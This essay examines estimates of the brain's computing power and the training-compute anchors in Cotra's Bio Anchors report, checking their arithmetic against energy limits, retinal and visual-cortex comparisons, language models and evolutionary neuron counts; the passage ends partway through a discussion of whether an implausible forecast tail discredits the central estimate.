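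He compares erasures to the mortar in a bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar, the amount of mortar in an old bridge shows how many bricks are enough for a new one, but only if the old bridge is made of brick.

If the brain did ordinary arithmetic, the ceiling would be lower. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so 7e21 erasures would allow only 9e20 operations. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the number of bits erased at between N and N log N for N-bit numbers. The digital multipliers Carlsmith looked at erase far more, about 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 1e19, but nobody has shown that the brain's operations resemble a digital multiplier's.

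The most serious objection to the first premise comes from reversible computing. A computer can avoid erasing bits if it always keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, for example by saving one of the two numbers it adds. Riedel says a known method of converting ordinary programs into reversible ones makes them at worst two or three times slower. So a brain could in principle do a huge amount of computation while erasing almost nothing.

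Riedel doubts that it does. Trillions of photons bounce off a flying rock towards someone's eyes, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, which means discarding a lot of information. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing bits is the natural way to compute. He said that if evolution had found useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

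The brain's wasteful use of energy is stronger evidence. Reversible computing saves energy only if the hardware loses almost none in other ways, but the brain's parts are large, warm and noisy, and they depend on chemical diffusion, which increases entropy. A single spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 times kT, and *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 1e5 times kT. At that energy per bit, synapses could carry only about 5e16 bits per second even if they used all of the brain's 20 watts.

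These energy requirements suggest lower ceilings. A 20-watt brain can use at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP each second. If the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least one molecule, the ceiling is 2e20 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that it takes at least ten, which would lower the ceiling to 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more persuasive than the one from erasures, and he points out that it barely relies on Landauer's limit. It depends on a judgement about how efficient living tissue can be. That judgement could be wrong, since cells use only about ten times Landauer's limit for each amino acid they add to a protein.

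The second premise fails if part of the brain does something useful that uses little energy but is very hard to simulate. Riedel accepts the ceiling provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much extra work, and he would find it fairly shocking if it couldn't. Carlsmith suggests looking for a counterexample elsewhere in biology, such as a system that does more than a FLOP's worth of useful computation while losing less energy than it takes to erase a bit.

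### What the energy limit can refute

If the premises hold, the limit rules out any claim that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom list Paul Thagard's protein-based estimate as 1e23, which is above the limit, but Carlsmith lists it as 1e21, which is below it. The limit doesn't rule out the estimate of 1e43 FLOP/s for simulating every molecule in a brain, because a simulation has to calculate what the molecules do and the brain doesn't.

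Simulating the brain's electrophysiology comes close to the energy limit. With 1e11 neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, 20 watts allows about 8.4 million bit erasures per synapse per second. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. If each FLOP erases 8 bits, the model needs 9.6 million erasures per synapse per second, slightly over the limit. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature therefore could not run it in real time with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. Sandberg concluded from a similar calculation that synapses are fairly efficient computers. Alternatively, the model may do far more arithmetic than is needed to reproduce a synapse's function.

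*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a newer estimate, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, and compares it with Landauer's limit. At 128 bits per operation, the minimum power is 2.37 watts, and the paper attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication. The estimate is therefore physically possible, but only if the brain operates within a factor of 1.26 of the limit. This is hard to reconcile with synapses that use about 100,000 times kT per bit. The brain probably doesn't do the equivalent of 6e18 high-precision operations a second.

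The true number of erasures may be far below the ceiling. Sandberg cites work by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf on chaotic networks of simple model neurons. Small differences between two states grow, while other differences disappear, so an observer with limited precision gradually loses information about the network's starting state. The networks lost roughly one bit per neuron per spike. A brain that behaved like this, with one spike per neuron per second, would lose 1e11 bits per second, almost eleven orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The models are much simpler than a brain, and Sandberg calls the bound very weak.

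The energy check isn't completely independent of Carlsmith's main range, since he based his firing rate partly on Lennie's analysis of the brain's energy supply. But scientists know the brain's power consumption to within about a factor of two, and the ceiling is more than 10,000 times the top of his range, so an error in the power figure couldn't account for the difference.

### Scaling up from the retina

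Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job software can already do, and scale up. Hans Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, which processes images before sending them on through about a million ganglion cells. In his experience with robots, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections per second for each ganglion cell:

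1e6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

By his figures, the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gave an estimate of 1e14 for the whole brain.

Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells spike in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that one network, by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, takes about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, and that another, by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, takes about 1e8. For a million cells, that is 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s.

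| How the brain compares with the retina | Factor | From Moravec's 1e9 | From 1e13 | From 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3–1e4 | 1e12–1e13 | 1e16–1e17 | 1e17–1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3–1e5 | 4e12–1e14 | 4e16–1e18 | 4e17–1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5–1e6 | 1e14–1e15 | 1e18–1e19 | 1e19–1e20 |

Scaling by mass gives a wide range because Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. With the heavier retina, Moravec's method gives 4e12 for the brain instead of 1e14. Scaling by synapses gives the highest totals, but it is the least independent method because it reuses the synapse count.

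Neural network results could show that low estimates are wrong. If the retina's job really takes 1e13 FLOP/s, a whole-brain estimate of 1e13 leaves nothing for the rest of the brain. But nobody has shown that smaller networks can't do the same job, and the figure per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. Maheswaranathan's network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell, and adding more cells increases only the work of its last layer. Carlsmith divides the computation among 2,500 cells. Dividing it among ten, a typical number for an experiment, would make every total based on this network about 200 times higher.

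The retina may also differ from the rest of the brain. It learns less, its cells have fewer connections than those in the cortex, and its signals mostly travel in one direction. These differences suggest that the brain needs more computation per gram than the retina does. Moravec argued that the retina could be unusually dense in computation because vision is so important for survival. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

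### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The visual cortex is more like the rest of the cortex, but it's harder to say what it does. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, roughly as often as for a person. It takes 1e9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so keeping up with them takes 1e10 FLOP/s. The total for the brain is then

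1e10 × m ÷ (f × v)

Here v is the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, which Carlsmith puts at 1% to 10%, and f is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that does comparable work. The last input, m, is how many times more computation the network would need to recognise images in unfamiliar conditions as reliably as a person does.

| Share doing comparable work | m | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
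|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 10 | 1e13–1e14 |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 100 | 1e15–1e16 |
| 1% of its first area, V1 | 1,000 | 3e16–3e17 |

Image classifiers develop units that detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) do. In one study of monkeys, a model built from such a network explained about half of the variation in V1 cells' spiking that was due to the images. But images accounted for only a small part of the cells' total activity. In mice, the animal's own movements also affect the V1 cells that respond to images.

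Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the highest value of m, and f may not have a meaningful value. He compares estimating f to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The totals also depend on the choice of task. A network that finds and labels every object in a picture can take 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and using such a network instead would raise every total in the table by the same factor.

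The comparison is still weak evidence that Carlsmith's main range isn't far too low. Getting a total well above 1e17 requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1. The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for speech recognition and translation. He supposed that speech recognition uses at least 0.1% of the brain and translation about 1%, which gave totals of 1e12 and 1e13. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, his comparisons suggest a total below 1e15.

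### Traffic between neurons

It may be easier to measure how much information moves around a brain than how much computation the brain does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a standard test in which a supercomputer searches a large random network. The score, in traversed edges per second or TEPS, is the number of links the machine follows each second. In a brain, the links are synapses, and each arriving spike counts as following one:

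1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

AI Impacts then found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s across eight supercomputers, or about 530 FLOPs per link. If brains have the same ratio, they perform the equivalent of about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

This estimate is much less independent of Carlsmith's than it looks, because both multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. The only new input is 530 FLOPs per spike, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. Comparing the two estimates could therefore reveal an error in his FLOPs per spike, but would miss any error in the synapse count or firing rate, since both estimates would contain it.

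The assumption that brains share the ratio is also doubtful. Supercomputers have so much arithmetic capacity partly because buyers want it for other work. Feng and colleagues' brain simulation used only about 1% of its machine's peak speed. If a brain needs only 1% of the arithmetic a supercomputer has for each link, the ratio drops to about 5 FLOPs and the total to between 1e14 and 3e15. The test networks also differ from brains. They average 32 links per node, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400.

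Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single chip. He reasoned that if two computers are about equally good in one respect, the best first guess is that they are equally good in others. The table applies this reasoning, one resource at a time, to a V100, which runs at 1e14 FLOP/s. The communication figures for the brain are Christiano's rough estimates, and the memory figure assumes one byte per synapse.

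| Resource | Brain | V100 | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 1e9 bytes per second | 3e11 bytes per second | 3e11 |
| Short-distance communication | 1e11 bytes per second | 1e12 bytes per second | 1e13 |
| Power | 20 watts | 300 watts | 7e12 |
| Memory | 1e14–1e15 bytes | 3e10 bytes | 3e17–3e18 |

The results differ by up to seven orders of magnitude, even though every row compares the same brain with the same chip. Brains and chips evidently have their resources in very different proportions, so a ratio taken from one is poor evidence about the other.

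### What current AI models use

Language models provide a check that hardly existed when Carlsmith wrote. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. The computation for one running copy is therefore roughly

2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second

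Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses 32 billion out of about a trillion. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the speed of a single copy at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, the two models need 3.7e12 and 3.2e12 FLOP/s, each less than 1% of what an Nvidia H100 chip can do. Relating each new token to the earlier text takes extra arithmetic, which can exceed all the other arithmetic when the text is very long.

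The companies with the strongest models don't publish how large those models are. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token, about thirty times as many as Kimi K2, would need 1e14 FLOP/s at the same speed. Running it ten times faster, or ten copies at once, would take 1e15 FLOP/s.

Current models routinely do Carlsmith's example task of writing working code for a complex software problem within an hour. Unless the closed models are thousands of times larger than the open ones, programming at this level needs far less than 1e18 FLOP/s. Because the models can do this kind of work, they are better evidence of the computing power it needs than any count of synapses.

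Language models are weaker evidence about everything else a brain does. A brain also controls a body and keeps learning as it works, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs. The models may also be more efficient than brains at particular tasks. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, but a computer can do it in one operation. So a model that programs well on 1e13 FLOP/s doesn't show that 1e13 FLOP/s would be enough for everything a brain does.

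### Where the checks agree

| Check | FLOP/s | What it could refute | Inputs shared with Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 7e21 | Claims that the brain's abilities need more | Brain's energy supply |
| ATP use | 2e19–2e20 | Claims that the brain's abilities need more | Brain's energy supply |
| Retina, edges and motion | 1e12–1e15 | Claims that a brain needs much more | Synapse count, in one version |
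| Retina, neural networks | 1e16–1e20 | Low totals, if no smaller network would do | Synapse count, in one version |
| Visual cortex | 1e13–3e17 | Claims that a brain needs much more | None |
| Traffic between neurons | 1e16–3e17 | Errors in the FLOPs per spike | Synapse count and firing rate |
| AI models | 3e12–1e14 | Claims that the tasks they do need more | None |

The checks agree most on how much computing power is more than necessary. The energy arguments make a requirement above about 1e21 FLOP/s hard to defend. Only the estimates based on neural networks that predict retinal spikes are clearly above 1e18 FLOP/s, and those networks may be much larger than the task requires.

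Below that, the estimates agree only loosely. Those from Moravec's retina and the language models point to 1e14 or less, while the traffic estimate starts at 1e16. Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 lies between them and also within the range from the visual cortex. But a central figure of 1e14 or 1e16 would have passed these checks about as well, so the checks support his range much more than any particular number in it.

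## Counting the computation of training and of evolution

The figures so far are for running a system as capable as a brain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), or Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It makes six guesses, called anchors, each starting from a fact about biology. All six assume the algorithms of 2020 and give a total in FLOP.

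### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor is the computation a human brain does while its owner grows up:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The estimate multiplies Cotra's central figure for the brain's computing rate by about 32 years, her guess at how long a person takes to reach peak productivity. Stopping at 18 would cut the total by less than half, so the exact age matters little. By this count, an upbringing takes only about ten times the 1e23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the computer game StarCraft.

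She doubted that so little would be enough, and multiplied the total by a thousand, to 1e27 FLOP. Machine learning systems need far more practice than people do. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, and found that the inventions used roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Training is more like making something than running it.

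The 1e24 FLOP total also leaves out the computation done by evolution, which may have given babies a head start in recognising faces or learning a language.

### From model size to training computation

Three of the other anchors extrapolate from the way neural networks behave as they grow. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation needed to run the model for one subjective second, which is a second's worth of experience at human speed, however fast the computer runs. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the "effective horizon length", the subjective time the model has to run before a data point shows whether a change made the model better or worse.

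For F she used 1e16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs. To estimate the number of parameters, she noted that ordinary networks do 1 to 100 FLOPs with each parameter per run, and guessed that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would match human speed. People speak about 2.5 words per second, for example, and react in about a quarter of a second. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per second. She settled on about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters, within the usual range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain.

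A worked example in her report uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With 3e14 parameters, that gives

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 lessons

or about two per parameter. If each lesson lasts one second, training takes 6.5e30 FLOP. If each lasts a year, it takes 2e38.

An error in the brain estimate has a larger effect here than in the lifetime anchor. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, the model takes ten times as much computation to run. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 6.3 times as much training data, and the training total rises 63-fold. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for running a brain becomes a range of about seven for training the model. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* mentions theoretical reasons to expect data to grow in direct proportion to model size, which would widen the range to eight.

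### How long a lesson lasts

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every token, while a model learning to write novels might work for a few subjective years before getting feedback on a book. She divided the possible horizon lengths into three anchors, and the table compares her medians with the formula's results at the middle of each range.

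| Anchor | Horizon | Middle of range | FLOP from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

The published medians are 2 to 20 times lower. She drew the inputs from probability distributions, so her medians needn't equal the product of the middle values. The report also gives 8.8 hours as the shortest lesson in the long range. This looks like a slip, because each range should span three orders of magnitude, and the stated median of one year would then require a lower limit of about 12 days.

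The argument for long horizons concerns how efficiently a model learns. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person, which standard training methods don't do. Developers might instead train a model to develop its own, better way of learning. But finding out which of two models learns better may mean letting both study something for months. Natural selection probably took about a generation to provide the same information, which for most of the relevant animals was months or years.

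There are several ways around this. People can often judge an action before they see its results, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A long decision may consist of short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota program, trained with a horizon of about two minutes, learned to beat people at the game, although a game takes about twenty minutes.

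Real training would probably mix lessons of different lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of lessons take a year and the rest take a second, the average lesson lasts more than three days. Cotra also tried a mixture with ten lengths, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the one before. A share q of the lessons has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next, and so on. The average lesson lasts 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if q is 0.2. Nobody knows which value of q is closer to the truth.

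Developers of language models already use such a mixture. They first train a model to predict the next token, then train it on people's judgements of whole answers. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the computation for each phase with its own horizon and adding the results.

### The genome anchor

Evolution selected genomes rather than specifying every synapse in a brain, and the human genome holds only about 7.5e8 bytes of information. The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs about that many adjustable parameters but still takes 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to run. With lessons of 1 to 32 years, the median training estimate is 3e33 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for the long-horizon anchor.

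Such a model would do more than ten million FLOPs per parameter each second, while Cotra expected an ordinary network to do about 30. She doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly, since they would need something as effective as the process by which genes build a brain. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long lessons.

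She also tested the anchor against the fact that, by 2020, nobody had trained a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She estimated that training an ordinary network with 3e9 parameters to do this, using one-hour lessons, would take 2e25 FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, which would explain why attempts had failed. (The printed formula has 1e11 parameters, but the answer fits 3e9.) She calculated that if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, training would cost only $2.25 million, and somebody should have succeeded.

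However, this lower figure assumes only one lesson per parameter. Her formula for the ordinary network gives about 28 lessons per parameter for a model this small, which raises the price to about $77 million. That is roughly a third of the ordinary network's price instead of a hundredth, so the failure is much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than she thought.

### Cotra's weights

Cotra chose the weights partly by asking how likely a given amount of computation, or less, was to be enough. She put 90% on the evolution anchor or something requiring less computation, 80% on the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less, and 35% on the three lowest anchors together.

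| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's median is 1e28 here, up from 1e27, because she lowered the probability of totals that companies could already afford in 2020. The weights are her judgements, and she expected other people's to differ. She combined the anchors by mixing their probability distributions using these weights, which avoids the mistake of averaging the totals.

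### The evolution total

The evolution anchor assumes that human methods of designing and training AI are only about as efficient as natural selection. It multiplies the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the combined computation per second of all the animals alive at any one moment.

Cotra dated the first neurons to about 6e8 years ago, which is 1.9e16 seconds, and rounded this to 1e16. For the animals she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms with an estimated population of 1e20 to 1e22. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, or a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. Then

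1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, writes that the anchor came to 1e45, which is ten thousand times Cotra's total. Cotra's text gives 1e41 throughout, and her inputs multiply to it, so 1e41 is the right figure for Bio Anchors. The forecaster Ege Erdil got 1e45 in a separate calculation based on the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and Alexander may have confused the two.

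An older estimate, based on insects rather than worms, is higher than Cotra's. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) assumes 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplies the result by ten to cover other animals. At 1,000 FLOP/s for a simple model of a neuron, these 1e25 neurons need 1e28 FLOP/s, or about 3e44 FLOP over a billion years. The estimate assumes about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra's worms have, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and three times as many seconds.

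They published their result as the speed a computer would need to repeat all this in one year, from 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s depending on the neuron model. Their inputs do give the upper figure, but they give about 1e34 for the lower one.

### How much of the total is worms

Alexander also writes that the anchor was right to ignore all animals except nematodes as a rounding error. The calculation does use only nematodes, but Cotra described the total computation in the smallest brains as roughly comparable to that in the largest. By her figures, the 7e9 people alive in 2020 performed 7e24 FLOP/s, not far below the nematodes' 1e25.

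She left people out because there were so few of them for most of history. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at under 1e7, which would mean at most 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' share. People therefore add a negligible amount to the total over evolutionary time, but insects and fish add enough to matter.

Ray (2018), in *How many neurons are there?*, estimated the neurons in each large group of animals:

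| Group | Neurons alive today |
|---|---|
| Nematodes | 1.2e23–7.7e23 |
| Insects, mites and other small land arthropods | 1e23–2e23 |
| Fish | 4e22–1.4e23 |

Leaving out the worms removes about 45% of the neurons if all three groups are at the low ends of their ranges and about 70% if all are at the high ends. A longer version of the estimate gives nematodes up to 2.7e24 neurons, which would be nearly 90% of the total. The worm populations in Ray's text imply 1.2e23 to 2.2e23 neurons, which matches neither upper figure. Even with the largest figure, removing the worms reduces the number of neurons by less than a factor of ten.

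*Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* gives a lower count of fish neurons. It estimates that soil ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes have 253 times as many neurons as humanity, and that wild birds, mammals and fish have 14.5 times as many. Humanity has about 7e20 neurons, so these come to roughly 1.8e23 and 1e22.

Neurons also differ in how much they compute. At 10,000 FLOP/s for 302 neurons, a worm's neurons do about 33 FLOP/s each. A human neuron does about 12,000 if the brain does 1e15, mainly because it has far more synapses. Using Ray's figures for insects and fish, the evolution total without any worms depends on which kind of neuron theirs resemble:

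| Insect and fish neurons | FLOP/s without worms | Total FLOP without worms |
|---|---|---|
| Like a worm's | 5e24–1.1e25 | 5e40–1.1e41 |
| Like a human's | 1.6e27–4e27 | 1.6e43–4e43 |

The true rate is probably between the two. Unless insect and fish neurons are nearly as simple as a worm's, worms do only a small part of the computation, and Cotra's total is too low because it omits the other animals.

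Ray also estimated the total neural activity in history from past biomass and the dates when insects evolved. The estimate was 1e32 to 7e32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, this is 1e41 to 7e41 FLOP. This result supports Cotra's multiplication, though not her choice of FLOP/s per neuron.

### Whether the computation helped

Even a correct total for the computation done by all animals could be far more than evolving human intelligence required. By the removal test, nematodes matter only if leaving them out would have changed how human intelligence evolved. Cotra used them to represent the average human ancestor, which was probably tiny for most of the period. But today's nematodes are on a different branch of the family tree, and most small animals in the past weren't human ancestors either.

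Suppose that 1e21 small animals were divided equally among a million species, and that our ancestors at any time belonged to just one of them. That species would have 1e15 members, and its computation over 1e16 seconds would be 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the 1e41 FLOP for all the animals. The other species may have mattered as food, parasites or rivals, but a simulation could represent many of them with simple rules instead of modelling their neurons.

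Natural selection also did much that had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the contest between parasites and immune systems, and lethal mutations that keep recurring. Intelligence itself was often a net disadvantage because it required energy and slowed growth, especially where animals died young. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, which might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing among these figures.

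Cotra agreed that people could improve on evolution. Food and space limit the size of an animal population, so there is no reason to expect it to be the most efficient size for evolving intelligence, and survival often depends on luck. She still kept the median at 1e41, partly as a rough allowance for things she hadn't counted. For example, simulating the DNA of an ancestor with only a few neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system.

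Existing AI systems are evidence that training can be far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training used as much computation as all the worms perform in a hundredth of a second. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) makes the same comparison for GPT-4, using an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of worm computation. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, GPT-4 should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

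The estimate of 1e41 could be too low, because evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, so its evolution here doesn't show that another attempt of the same length would succeed. Erdil estimated that allowing for this would raise the total by up to six orders of magnitude, but noted that no change might be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared recently.

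### The cost of simulating the world

Even a perfect count of neural activity would leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, points out that repeating evolution would require computing this environment too, because what neurons do depends on what the animal senses. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo needed a simulated Go board as well as a network. If the environment takes more computation than the brains, 1e41 FLOP wouldn't be enough to repeat evolution, and the anchor wouldn't be an upper bound, as some readers thought it was.

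The extra computation depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere mentions the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware of about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a planned weather supercomputer of 6e16 FLOP/s. Running one copy of either in real time for 1e16 seconds would take 5e27 or 6e32 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41. But one copy of Minecraft could hardly simulate the surroundings of 1e21 animals. If each animal needed its own copy, the total would be 5e48 FLOP.

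One reply to Sempere estimated that simulating the environment could use 4e24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the worms' brains use, without noticeably changing the total. That is 8e9 FLOP/s for each of the Earth's 5e14 square metres, or nearly 1e12 for each square ten metres on a side. This should be enough for quite detailed physics, and a program could reduce the computation further by concentrating on the places where animals are. The same amount divided among the worms would be only 4,000 FLOP/s each.

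Sempere wasn't sure the world could be divided so neatly. Animals and objects move from one square to another, and what happens in each square has to stay consistent with what happens in its neighbours. The simulation would also need to give the animals bodies, with senses and limbs. Simple organisms also solve many problems without neurons, for example with their immune systems, so some of the relevant computation might be in neither the brains nor the physics.

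A simpler world might work as well as a copy of nature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better. They also suggested that a program could test a creature's abilities with far less computation than its brain would use in a lifetime. The Bio Anchors formula leaves out the environment's computation because running the model is expected to take most of the total. This is clearly true of a model that learns from text.

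These are good reasons to think that intelligence could evolve in a world that takes less computation to simulate, but relying on them gives up the anchor's main advantage, which is that evolution is known to have produced intelligence once in the real world. Nobody has shown that it would do so in a world of simple games. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to find the simplest adequate environment. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because the answer would have depended on speculation about what evolution could have worked with rather than on what actually happened.

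Simulating every detail isn't practical either. They cite a blogger who estimated the computation needed to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom. The estimate multiplies 1e10 people by 1e28 atoms per person, a factor of a million for everything else, and 1e16 seconds, which gives 1e60 FLOP. It assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which is almost certainly too little.

The figure of 1e41 FLOP estimates the computation that brains did during evolution. It is an upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution only if a fairly simple world would be enough. Sempere expected the objection to change most people's forecasts only slightly, because the evolution anchor has little weight in Bio Anchors.

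### A limit from sunlight

Erdil's calculation needs neither a count of animals nor a design for their world. It starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun and radiates back into space, about 4e24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, Landauer's limit is 3e-23 joules per bit erased, so this energy would pay for about 1e47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

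| Reason | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 4–5 |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2–3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

Together these reductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's result was 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of reductions gives 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP over the same period.

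Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower this limit by replacing the theoretical minimum with a human's efficiency. They assumed that a person gets more FLOPs per joule than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight just warms the ground, water or air. Their upper bounds were 6e40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2e40 FLOP using the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's total.

The energy figures don't lead to these results. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOPs from each joule, and the Earth receives 4e33 joules in a billion years:

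5e13 × 4e33 = 2e47 FLOP

This is about three million times the published 6e40, so Ahuja and Schmidt's calculation must have used other inputs or contained an error. They released it as a draft after about two months of part-time research. If we also apply Erdil's allowance for energy that doesn't contribute to evolution, 2e47 falls to between 2e44 and 2e45, which is close to his own figure and thousands of times Cotra's.

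The energy supply therefore gives no reason to lower the evolution anchor. At the brain's efficiency, the worms' 1e25 FLOP/s would take about 2e11 watts, less than two millionths of the power the Earth receives from the sun. Sunlight also doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate the environment, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a physical process than the process itself uses.

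## Whether an implausible tail discredits the central estimate

Cotra gave a weight of 10% to the evolution anchor, whose total comes from counting worms. She gave another 10% to the possibility that training needs more computation than any anchor predicts. Some critics think that a tail like this, meaning the part of a probability distribution far from its centre, discredits the whole forecast. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

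- The distribution gives a real probability to outcomes that we know are wrong.
- A sound method would not do this.
- So the method is unsound, and we shouldn't trust its centre either.

The argument that an implausible tail discredits the central estimate has some intuitive force. Suppose a surveyor values a house at $400,000 but adds that there is a 10% chance it is worth more than every other house in the country put together. Most buyers would look for another surveyor rather than ignore the 10% claim and trust the $400,000 valuation.

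### Testing the premises

Nobody in 2020 knew that Cotra's high tail was wrong. Critics object that her figure of 1e41 FLOP includes computation by the world's worms, most of which had little to do with the evolution of human intelligence. That makes the figure a poor guess, but training could still take that much computation for other reasons. For example, current methods might keep producing mediocre models, or a transformative model might have to be far larger than a brain. By contrast, part of the low tail was already known to be wrong, because some of her anchors initially gave a meaningful probability to totals that developers had reached without producing transformative AI.

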